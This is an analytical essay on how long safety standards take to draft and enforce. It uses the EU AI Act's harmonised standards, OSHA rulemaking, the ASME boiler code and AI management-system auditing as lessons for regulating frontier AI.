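In March 2020, University of Southampton researchers and local businesses built a prototype of a reusable respirator hood, the PeRSo, within a week, and doctors and nurses were soon piloting it. According to Hallett, the developers got none of the official help that large manufacturers received. BSI accepted the hood as an alternative to FFP3 masks that summer, but the developers waited several more months, first for laboratory capacity and then for regulators who were waiting for each other to decide.

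ASTM and CEN's textile committee took months longer and dealt with fit and leakage more fully. Some of the extra time may have come from their more formal procedures or from the less severe shortage of masks when they worked, so it is hard to tell how much the fuller treatment added. A committee writing emergency rules for AI would have much less to borrow, because there is no counterpart to ISO 80601-2-12 or the artificial lung for testing whether a model is too dangerous to release.

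## The European standards for the AI Act, from request to legal effect

In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act, and gave them until April 2025. They published the first one in July 2026. By then the delay had helped to change the law, so officials, committee members and critics have had to explain the delay. Their explanations make this an unusually well-documented attempt to write formal safety standards for AI.

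The standards cover high-risk AI systems, meaning those whose failure could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, such as systems used in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. The Commission's list of subjects includes no limits on the capabilities of frontier models. The case is therefore better evidence of how fast a large committee can write rules for a law than of how fast anyone can set a threshold for dangerous capabilities.

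### From a request to a legal presumption

Since 1985 EU product laws have set out only essential requirements and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. The AI Act follows this pattern. It obliges the provider of a high-risk system to manage risks, for example, and a standard is supposed to explain how. Getting from the law to a usable standard takes five steps:

1. The Commission sends the standards bodies a request that lists the legal requirements to cover. They can refuse it.
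2. JTC 21, the joint AI committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, writes the drafts. Its experts join through their national standards bodies.
3. The national bodies open each draft to public comment and vote on it. This stage is the enquiry.
4. The committee deals with the comments, the national bodies normally hold a final vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
5. The Commission checks the standard against the law. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

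Only the last step has legal effect. A provider that follows a cited standard has a presumption of conformity, which means, according to the European Commission, that an authority has to disprove compliance. An annex to each standard shows which clauses correspond to which requirements of the act, and the presumption covers only those requirements.

The Commission doesn't write any of the text, but it tries to catch problems early. It told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials were observing JTC 21. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft. When the Commission relied on outside consultants to assess standards for other laws, those standards often failed the final check or needed more revision. Even after citation, a member state or the European Parliament can object, and the Commission can then restrict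 or withdraw the citation.

### Three years and five months for the first standard

The original deadline was never realistic. It fell about 101 weeks after the request, and ISO's default path takes 98 weeks without any time for writing. If European procedures take about as long, the Commission had allowed only about three weeks to draft standards on ten subjects.

CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays in September 2024. In April 2025, according to Kroet, they expected to finish in 2026. The Commission replaced its request on 23 June 2025. The new request, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), nevertheless called for all the work by 31 August, ten weeks later. It also gave the two bodies two months to update their work programme, so the updated programme was due about a week before the work. JTC 21's secretariat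 seems to have understood the deadline for the work differently. Its presentation to national governments that September, Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), gave the date as August 2026.

The first standard to complete the process was EN 18286, on quality management. It entered enquiry on 30 October 2025, seven weeks later than planned, according to CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry, *prEN 18286* (2025). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation to 14 October.

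| Step | Date | Time since the step before |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 22 May 2023 | |
| First full draft, at the start of the enquiry | 30 October 2025 | 2 years 5 months |
| Publication | July 2026 | 8 months |
| First effect, through citation | 14 October 2026 | 3 months |

It took nearly three years and two months from the request to a published standard, and nearly three years and five months to one with legal effect. JTC 21 missed the Commission's timetable, but it was not unusually slow for standards work, since ISO reported an average of 3.6 years for 2002. Almost three-quarters of the time passed before the public saw a full draft. The table also leaves out anything the committee learned in the nearly two years it existed before the request.

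The last two steps went fairly quickly. When the enquiry began, the catalogue listed a publication date of 31 January 2027, and CEN and CENELEC published more than six months ahead of it. The Commission's assessment then took only three months, perhaps because its officials had already read the drafts.

EN 18286 is a management-system standard. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes a framework that any organisation providing AI systems can use for governance, documentation and control over a system's whole life. The standard does not specify how accurate a recruitment system must be or how much bias it may show.

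It also has little practical use yet, because the obligations it supports will not apply until 2 December 2027 at the earliest, more than four and a half years after the request. Until then, providers can follow the standard to prepare, but they have no legal duty that the presumption would help them meet.

### The other standards in December 2026

At the start of December 2026, EN 18286 was the only requested standard known to have been published and cited. CEN and CENELEC had aimed to make the main standards available by the end of the year.

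| Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|
| Quality management | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
| Logging (automatic record-keeping) | National draft of July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | National draft of July 2026 |
| Risk management | Close to enquiry in late 2025 |
| Datasets, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, conformity assessment | In preparation in late 2025 |

The risk-management entry comes from CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*, which also reported that work on the remaining standards had intensified. The Slovenian editions of the logging and cybersecurity drafts, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) and *prEN 18282* (2026), are both dated 1 July 2026. The Slovenian edition of the EN 18286 draft is dated 1 January 2026, two months after the enquiry on that draft began, so the enquiries on the logging and cybersecurity drafts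 probably began around May.

At the pace of EN 18286, CEN and CENELEC would publish the logging and cybersecurity standards in about January 2027 and the Commission would cite them in about April, leaving providers seven to eight months before their obligations begin. At the same pace, a standard that had not reached enquiry by December 2026 would be cited in November 2027 at the earliest, at most a few weeks before the obligations begin. The Commission's request also expires on 28 February 2027, so the slowest subjects will need an extension or a new request.

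The Commission is drafting fallback guidelines in case further delays cause key standards to miss the 2027 date, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*.

### Why the drafting took so long

JTC 21 started work before the AI Act became law. The Commission's May 2023 request referred to its proposal for the Act, and the EU published the final text only in July 2024, so the committee spent its first 14 months writing detailed rules for provisions that politicians were still negotiating. Another 11 months passed before the Commission adapted its request to the final text. The early start was meant to save time and probably did let the experts get to know the subject, but it also meant that they had to revise work they had already done.

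The committees also had little established practice to write down, so they had to invent some of it before they could agree on it. The Commission wanted standards that reflected the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which it defined as capability based on consolidated findings and accepted as good practice. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, points out that no state of the art existed for parts of the act.

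JTC 21's size is a more debatable explanation. Organisations from more than 20 countries take part, and its secretariat reported that many of the experts were new to standards drafting. Smith calls it one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory and adds that the standards bodies had limited resources. Newcomers need time to learn the rules and can slow meetings. But in Farrell and Simcoe's model of committees, participants without a rival proposal add little delay, so size alone probably explains less than the disagreements about what the standards should require.

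International standards could have filled some of the gaps, as they did for the NIST cybersecurity framework and the British ventilator specification. The Commission allowed JTC 21 to use ISO and IEC texts only if they were consistent with the act's definitions, objectives and obligations, and with EU values. ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard published in 2023, did not qualify because the Commission found that its goals and definitions did not match those of the act's quality-management system, which has to ensure compliance with the law. JTC 21 therefore had to write a new standard on the same subject.

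The order of completion suggests that the lack of established practice was the main cause of delay. The changing law and the crowded committee slowed work on every subject, but quality management, for which committees have decades of earlier examples, was finished first. Accuracy and robustness, which require measurements, are among the last. Work on familiar subjects can also be slow, and Smith notes that the revision of Europe's cement standard has gone on for more than a decade.

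### The exceptional measures of October 2025

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which supervise the two organisations' committees, met from 14 to 16 October 2025 and changed the procedure for the late AI standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* sets out two measures.

First, the boards asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of experts already active in the work. This group would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups "for information and final comments". Normally the working groups write the text and decide when it is ready.

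The second measure allows CEN and CENELEC to publish a draft without a final vote if the national bodies approve it at the enquiry stage. JTC 21 will deal with the comments from the enquiry in the next version, which it will begin preparing immediately after publication. Someone who finds a mistake during the enquiry can therefore either try to persuade national bodies to reject the whole draft or wait for the second edition. Meanwhile, the mistake may have legal effect unless the Commission notices it and refuses to cite the standard.

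Committee members objected within days. MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reported that leaders of several of the AI standards projects asked the two bodies to restore the consensus process. They argued that letting handpicked experts finish the drafts broke the bodies' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, reported that members also warned of serious unintended consequences.

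CEN and CENELEC replied the same day that the step was exceptional and meant to ensure timely delivery, as reported in MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025). Their longer statement said that the working groups would still see each draft and that the enquiry would stay open to everyone. They had also consulted the European organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests in standards work.

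The reply is more convincing about secrecy than about consensus. Outsiders kept their right to comment, but the working groups lost control of the text, and neither group could count on changing it before publication. According to CMS, the affected drafts deal with trustworthiness, datasets and bias, on which agreement was proving particularly difficult. The boards therefore did less to seek consensus where there was the most disagreement. The objectors also had an interest in the outcome, because the measure took work away from the projects they led, but they knew the drafts better than almost anyone.

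The draft of EN 18286 was about to enter enquiry when the boards met, so it does not show whether the drafting group works. The logging standard, part of the trustworthiness framework, is a better test. Its draft apparently reached enquiry about seven months after the decision. If the national bodies approve it, the wait before publication will show how much time skipping the final vote saves.

The boards' target of the last quarter of 2026 was also too late, because the high-risk obligations were due to apply on 2 August that year. Even if the boards had met it, providers would have been without standards for at least two months.

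### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Outsiders can comment on a finished draft, but they can find out little about who wrote it or why. In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of its Working Group 2, which drafted EN 18286. The Commission answered in August that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations and did not receive the agendas and minutes directly.

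The standards bodies treat unfinished projects as confidential. Even the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), published to help more people take part in JTC 21, refers readers to their national bodies for details of any standard.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that a few large companies dominated the work, and that harmonised standards are part of EU law and should meet its requirements for openness. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and open the minutes and working documents to the public. The Commission replied that standardisation is a private, independent activity, and that its duty is to monitor the process and check the result.

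The case law supports part of the complaint. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice treated a harmonised standard as part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished standards. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted in April 2026 that the court had not decided whether this interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants (European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*).

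Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026, 16 months after the complaint and six weeks after the Commission had cited the first standard. In the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and had reviewed the substance of their standards. But she encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions. Her office announced the decision two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

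A committee could publish its minutes and its members' employers without delaying a vote, whereas an extra ballot adds weeks. Some experts might speak less freely if their employers' rivals could read the minutes. That is a reason to keep certain technical discussions private, but hardly a reason to withhold the list of participants.

### Moving the law to fit the standards

On 19 November 2025, a month after the exceptional measures, the European Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk obligations. Under its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the obligations would apply six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other adequate support existed, and no later than 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028.

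The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, kept those last dates and dropped the link. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the obligations apply as follows:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the act, such as hiring and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Safety components of products that other EU laws cover | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

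The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original dates. The EU legislators agreed on it less than eight months after the proposal, slightly less time than EN 18286 took to go from enquiry to publication. Their reasons for changing the dates included late standards, but also the late appointment of national authorities and delays in setting up conformity assessment, so the dates might have changed even if the standards had been on time.

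#### Whether a law should wait for its standards

Providers have a reasonable case for waiting. The act's requirements are general, and a company that interprets them alone may build the wrong controls and pay to replace them when the standard comes out. National authorities may also interpret the same requirements differently. The regulation cites the extra cost and the risk of uneven enforcement. Small companies suffer most, because they can't afford as much legal advice.

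On the other hand, the standards are a voluntary way to show compliance with the mandatory essential requirements, and companies can use other ways. People whose job applications an AI system rejects need protection whether or not the standards are finished. The extra 16 months also enlarge the group of systems that may never have to comply. If a provider has lawfully put one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the new date, it can keep selling that type of system without meeting the new obligations until it significantly changes the design.

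Tying the dates to the standards would also reward delay, because companies can hold out longer when they earn more without a standard. Under the Commission's proposal, a company that expected high compliance costs would have gained time whenever JTC 21 failed to agree. The proposal's latest possible dates would have limited that gain but not removed it. There is no evidence that companies deliberately slowed JTC 21, though it would be hard to find any without public minutes.

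A pause on frontier AI would create the opposite incentive. Laboratories would lose money until the committee agreed on a standard, so they might accept a weak one.

Fixed dates avoid rewarding delay only if companies believe the dates will hold. The EU has now moved these dates once, a few days before the first of them, and a company could reasonably expect it to move them again. A fallback text would make the dates more credible, because the law could then apply on time even without the committee's standards. The AI Act lets the Commission write such a text, called common specifications. In University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, Karen Yeung and co-author Shaw go further and call for the Commission to take charge of politically contested digital standards in this way from the start, through a more open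 and accountable process.

However, a fallback has to be ready in time. The 2026 regulation lists common specifications and alternative guidance among the items that were late, although the Commission had mentioned possible "alternative solutions" in April 2025. The Commission's current fallback guidelines should be easier to finish, since it has until December 2027 and can draw on JTC 21's drafts. Guidelines would not bring a presumption of conformity, and the regulation now confirms that codes of practice, such as the one for general-purpose AI, do not either.

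### Two cybersecurity laws

The EU had already postponed obligations under another law for the same reason. Under the Radio Equipment Directive, which covers wireless products, the Commission added cybersecurity obligations that were to apply from August 2024. It requested standards in August 2022, and CEN and CENELEC published them, as the EN 18031 series, in August 2024. The Commission therefore moved the obligations to August 2025. It cited the standards in January 2025, with restrictions. For example, a manufacturer gets no presumption of conformity if it lets users go without a password.

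These standards took two years from request to publication and two and a half years from request to citation, each about a year less than EN 18286. The comparison supports two of the explanations for JTC 21's delay, because the Commission had settled the cybersecurity obligations before it made the request and security engineers had established practices to draw on. Smith also writes that, until the citation, nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive assessment by an outside body, because they could not rely on a harmonised standard to assess their own products.

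The Commission waited until the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most hardware and software sold in the EU, was final before requesting standards for it. The EU adopted the act on 23 October 2024, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 3.2.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) followed less than four months later. The Commission sent the request to ETSI, the EU's telecommunications standards body, as well as to CEN and CENELEC. The main obligations apply from 11 December 2027, 34 months after the request. EN 18286 took almost 41 months to reach citation and EN 18031 took 30, so the timetable is feasible for a subject with established practice. However, the last group of standards is due on 30 October 2027, six weeks before manufacturers have to comply, which leaves little room for delay.

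## Making a standard binding and checking compliance

A published standard becomes binding only when a legislature or regulator requires it, or a customer or insurer writes it into a contract. Few manufacturers can redesign products, train staff and book a laboratory if they receive the standard six weeks before they must comply. Assessors also need training to check compliance, and laboratories need equipment and accreditation, an official finding that they are competent to run the tests.

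The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates safety in most private workplaces, has made standards binding in three ways since 1971. It has adopted existing standards in bulk, written new rules through the ordinary legal procedure, and issued emergency standards that take effect immediately.

### Adopting existing standards in bulk

The law that created OSHA was signed on 29 December 1970. It required the agency to turn existing consensus standards into binding rules within two years and let it skip public comment, according to *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a study by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. OSHA's own list of milestones dates the first adoption to 29 May 1971, five months after the law was signed, and the rules took effect in August. OSHA adopted more than 4,000 general rules within its first year. It had almost no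 drafting to do because outside committees had already written them.

OSHA was much less ready to enforce the standards. The U.S. Department of Labor's *George Guenther Administration, 1971-1973*, a history of the agency under its first head, describes how OSHA expected the states to do most of the inspecting and hired few inspectors of its own, although there were five million workplaces to cover. OSHA set up its training institute in January 1972, about five months after the rules took effect. Large companies already knew the standards, but many small ones did not. One clause specified the shape of toilet seats. While the standards were voluntary, a firm could ignore a clause that made no sense on its premises, but now an inspector could penalise it for doing so.

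Members of Congress introduced more than 80 bills in 1972 to limit OSHA's powers. Congress twice voted to exempt small employers, and the exemption failed only because President Nixon vetoed the spending bills that contained it. In 1977 OSHA began reviewing more than a thousand of the standards and told its inspectors to ignore violations unrelated to safety or health, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Eula Bingham Administration, 1977-1981*. OSHA revoked 928 provisions the next year. Marshall (1981), the labor secretary, reported in *Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA)* that they made up about a tenth of the text.

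That is weaker evidence against bulk adoption than it seems, because nine-tenths of the text survived and workers had enforceable protection in the meantime. Failing to update the surviving rules did more lasting harm. OSHA wrote on its 30th anniversary that some of the 1971 standards were still in effect, including exposure limits for more than 400 toxic substances. An AI regulator could copy OSHA's method only if it had a comparable stock of standards to adopt, but most AI standards published so far concern management and terminology.

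### Seven years for an ordinary rule

GAO found that the 58 significant standards OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010 took an average of seven years and nine months from OSHA's first public step to the final rule. The quickest standard took 15 months and the slowest, on scaffolds in construction, took 19 years. On average, about four and a half years passed before OSHA published a proposal.

OSHA spends much of that time gathering evidence. The courts require it to show that a hazard poses a significant risk, and that every affected industry can afford the remedy and has the technology for it. Staff gather the data by visiting workplaces, but usually only with the owner's permission. A survey takes at least a year to design and get approved, and consulting a panel of small businesses adds about eight months. Priorities also shift because the head of the agency typically changes every three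 years. About five people typically work on a standard.

Congress or the courts set time frames for nine of the 58 standards, and those took 55 months on average, compared with about 100 for the other 49. Deadlines probably helped, but Congress also excused at least three of the nine from some procedures, so the deadlines cannot account for the whole difference.

OSHA hurried two rules without such help, and both were overturned. The 15-month rule updated exposure limits for more than 400 substances. A court struck it down in 1992 because OSHA had not shown a significant risk for each substance separately. In 2000 OSHA finished an ergonomics rule covering injuries from strain and repetitive work, a year after proposing it. Nearly 50 full-time staff had worked on it while other standards waited, and Congress annulled it within months.

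Like ISO's averages, the 93-month average leaves out unfinished standards. In 2012, OSHA was still working on rules for silica dust (begun in 1997), beryllium (2000) and walking surfaces (2003). It issued them in 2016 and 2017, after about 19, 17 and 13 years respectively. OSHA estimates that a typical rule takes 52 to 138 months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA)* (2022).

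Drafting took up only a small part of the time OSHA needed to regulate construction cranes. OSHA announced the project in July 2002 and brought employers, unions and crane makers together in July 2003. They agreed on a complete text within a year. OSHA then took four years to turn it into a proposal and almost two more to issue the final rule, in August 2010. The rule gave crane operators until November 2014 to get certified. It seemed to require certification for particular lifting capacities, which two of the four accredited testing organisations did not offer. OSHA therefore postponed the deadline twice, by four years in total, and dropped the capacity requirement in 2018.

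### Emergency standards

OSHA can issue an emergency temporary standard without notice or comment if workers face "grave danger" and the standard is necessary to protect them. It takes effect on publication, but OSHA has to replace it with a permanent one within six months, which is far less time than a permanent standard normally takes.

OSHA has issued 11 emergency temporary standards, nine of them between 1971 and 1983. Courts blocked six at least in part. Three of the others went unchallenged, and one, on the chemical acrylonitrile, survived a challenge and became permanent within ten months. In 1983 OSHA used an emergency standard to lower the limit for asbestos, and estimated that six months of the lower limit would eventually save at least 80 lives. The court found the projection too uncertain and thought OSHA could achieve much the same by enforcing the old limit more strictly. The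 projection drew on decades of studies of asbestos workers, and a regulator who had to prove grave danger from an unreleased AI model would have less evidence.

The other two emergency standards came in 2021. The first, for health-care employers, appeared on 21 June, 15 months after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. OSHA withdrew most of it on 27 December because the six months had passed without a permanent standard. The second, published on 5 November, required companies with 100 or more employees to make their workers get vaccinated or take weekly tests. An appeals court suspended it the next day, and another revived it on 17 December. OSHA promised not to penalise anyone before 10 January 2022, and the Supreme Court suspended the standard again on 13 January.

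The Supreme Court objected to OSHA's claim of authority, not to how quickly it acted. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 (OSH Act)* (2024), the court held that the law probably let OSHA set workplace safety standards but not "broad public health measures". A legislature could avoid this problem by giving an AI regulator explicit emergency powers.

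Mining regulators have had more success with emergency standards. The Mine Safety and Health Administration issued five between 1987 and 2012, and nobody challenged them in court. The agency regulates a single industry and inspects every mine at least twice a year, so it knows the hazards firsthand. Frontier AI is closer in this respect to mining than to the millions of workplaces OSHA covers, because a regulator could keep inspectors at every leading laboratory.

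OSHA can also act without a specific standard. Employers have a general legal duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards, and OSHA used this duty against Walmart after a crowd of about 2,000 holiday shoppers trampled a worker to death in 2008. But OSHA must prove that the industry already recognised the hazard, which is difficult when the hazard is new.

### The boiler code

On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The building collapsed and burned, and 58 people died. Investigators blamed a crack under the overlapping edges of the boiler's plates, where an inspector could not see it. After another explosion in nearby Lynn, the state passed a law in 1907 creating a Board of Boiler Rules. Ohio adopted similar rules in 1911.

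Manufacturers might now have to build a different boiler for each state. In 1911 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) appointed a committee to write a uniform code. The committee circulated a draft in 1913, which drew heavy criticism. ASME adopted a revised version early in 1915, about three and a half years after appointing the committee.

The core of the code was a formula for the highest pressure at which a boiler could run:

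P = (T × t × E) / (R × F)

T is the steel's tensile strength, t is the plate's thickness, E is the strength of the riveted joint as a share of the plate's strength, R is the inside radius, and F is a safety factor, which was 5 for new boilers. For a new boiler with steel of 55,000 pounds per square inch, half-inch plate, a joint that keeps 80% of the plate's strength and a radius of 36 inches, the pressure limit is 122 pounds per square inch. An inspector could read the strength stamped on the plate, measure the rest and compare this limit with the safety valve's setting.

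The code dealt with the hidden cracks differently, by restricting the design that caused them. It allowed overlapping joints along the shell only in small boilers at low pressure, and required larger ones to have plates that met edge to edge under covering strips. Inspectors didn't have to look for these cracks in boilers without overlapping joints. An AI rule could similarly forbid a training practice whose effects nobody can measure, provided auditors can tell from a company's records whether it used the practice.

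The code had no legal force, so its supporters had to persuade one state after another to adopt it. South Carolina did not pass its boiler safety law until 2005, 90 years after the code. The supporters had help from insurers, who had been inspecting boilers since the 1860s because they paid for the damage when boilers exploded. States often accepted an insurer's inspection in place of their own. But each state judged inspectors by its own standards, so a boiler that had passed inspection in one state could be inspected again in another. In 1919 state chief inspectors founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors to agree on common qualifications for inspectors.

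| | Standards adopted in 1971 | OSHA crane rule | Vaccination or testing standard | ASME boiler code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | December 1970 | July 2002 | September 2021 | 1911 |
| First full draft | existed already | July 2004 | November 2021 | 1913 |
| Publication | May 1971 | August 2010 | November 2021 | 1915 |
| First effect | August 1971 | November 2010 | November 2021, for one day | after 1915, state by state |
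| Later step in checking | inspector training from January 1972 | operator certificates settled in 2018 | withdrawn in January 2022 | common qualifications for inspectors from 1919 |

### Who can audit an AI company

An AI company that wants a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard, hires a certification firm, which is checked by a national accreditation body. ISO/IEC 42006 sets out what these firms need, including auditors who understand AI and enough time for each audit. ISO and IEC published it in July 2025, 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001.

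Certification began before it was available. Amazon's cloud business announced an accredited certificate in November 2024 and Anthropic announced one in January 2025, 11 and 13 months after ISO/IEC 42001 came out. The standard therefore had its first effect by November 2024. Auditors could begin under the general rules for management systems because they already knew how to interview staff and examine records.

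Those skills don't extend to testing models. An auditor who meets ISO/IEC 42006 can establish that a company follows its procedure for assessing dangerous capabilities, but the auditor doesn't have to repeat the assessment for the company to be certified. Accrediting a laboratory to run such assessments would require a test method that different laboratories can repeat. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), a study based on interviews with 23 organisations, describes the same problem among companies preparing for the EU's AI Act. One manufacturer could document how it had developed its system but did not know which methods of validating its performance an authority would accept.

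Governments are in a similar position. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used public information up to 31 August 2026 to assess 24 countries. Most were relatively well prepared in laws and institutions but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and compliance. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The assessment may miss expertise that governments have not disclosed, but its findings are consistent with what happened at OSHA, which had rules before it had trained people to enforce them.

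The EU calls its independent assessors notified bodies, and national authorities have to designate them. Delays in setting up this system were among the reasons for postponing the AI Act's high-risk obligations. These delays matter less for hiring software and most other listed uses, because the act lets providers of those systems assess themselves. Providers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can choose self-assessment only if they apply harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. When standards are late, more of these providers need a notified body, and the notified bodies are also behind schedule.

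### A year for firms to comply

Most of the companies that Kilian and colleagues interviewed thought they would need at least 12 months to comply with a single standard, even with outside help. They based this on their experience with earlier standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, which covers information security. JTC 21, the European committee, was planning about 35 AI standards at the time. The companies expected to spend roughly €100,000 to €300,000 a year on compliance, and some wanted a transition period of at least two years.

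These estimates come from companies that would benefit from a later deadline. Kilian sits on the board of the German AI Association and runs a company that tests AI systems. The sample also leans towards start-ups, and medical companies with experience of regulation were more confident. But the dates of the first ISO/IEC 42001 certificates support the estimates, since Amazon and Anthropic took about a year despite having far more money than a start-up. They may have spent part of that year waiting for an accredited certifier.

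Most of the European standards will come out less than twelve months before the postponed obligations begin. At the pace of EN 18286, the logging and cybersecurity standards would come out about 11 months before that date, and the slowest ones less than four months before it.

Companies can start some compliance work before a standard is finished. Kilian and colleagues found that larger start-ups had been preparing since mid-2023, before any of the standards existed, while early-stage companies tended to wait for detailed guidance. Public drafts would therefore help early-stage companies most, although a company that builds to a draft may have to redo work if the committee changes it.

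### What frontier AI laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practice. The act doesn't name a standard or require a developer to meet one. Developers must describe how they use outside assessors, but they don't have to hire any. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

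The AI Act goes further in principle, because its presumption of conformity could also cover general-purpose models. But Kilian and colleagues noted in March 2025 that the Commission had not requested a harmonised standard for these models. The Commission's revised request that June was again for high-risk systems. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in effect since 22 January 2026, places safety duties on developers of the largest models and leaves the details of compliance to the science ministry.

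None of these laws holds a developer to a limit set by a standards body. Under California's wording, however, legislators need not amend the law when a useful standard appears. Developers would have to describe how they had incorporated it, and the public could see who had not. This requirement is much weaker than a licence condition, but it would create a record of use before anyone made the standard compulsory.

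### Publishing before anyone can audit

A standard that nobody can audit can do harm. A company can claim to follow it with little fear of contradiction, which gives customers and politicians false confidence and puts more careful competitors at a disadvantage. If a regulator enforces it anyway, inspectors will concentrate on whatever is easy to see. OSHA's early inspectors could check a toilet seat in seconds but needed equipment and training to measure exposure to a toxic dust.

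Waiting also has drawbacks. Certification firms have little reason to train auditors for a standard that doesn't exist, and companies discover unworkable clauses only when they try to follow them. ISO/IEC 42001 was in use for more than a year and a half before its auditors had a standard of their own. The British ventilator specification was likewise published early and revised as doctors learned more.

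OSHA's experience supports publishing a standard early and delaying penalties clause by clause. An auditor can already check whether an AI company reports incidents on time, keeps its test records and restricts access to its models, so a law could enforce those duties at once. A limit on dangerous capabilities could start as a requirement to run a specified test and disclose the result, then become binding once independent laboratories could reproduce the scores. But the clauses that matter most for a pause would bind last, and a company with a dangerous model could meanwhile comply with everything enforceable. Until those clauses bind, a regulator would need a general duty like OSHA's or the power to stop a particular release.

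Standards published early also need a dependable way to correct mistakes. OSHA's law sets no timetable for reviewing standards, which helps explain why limits from 1971 lasted for decades. The Clean Air Act, by contrast, requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its standards for hazardous air pollutants at least every eight years, according to GAO. Eight years would be too long for AI, because leading models can outgrow a test in eight months. A rule that expired quickly would put more pressure on the regulator than a duty to review, but it would also give companies a reason to obstruct its replacement until it lapsed.
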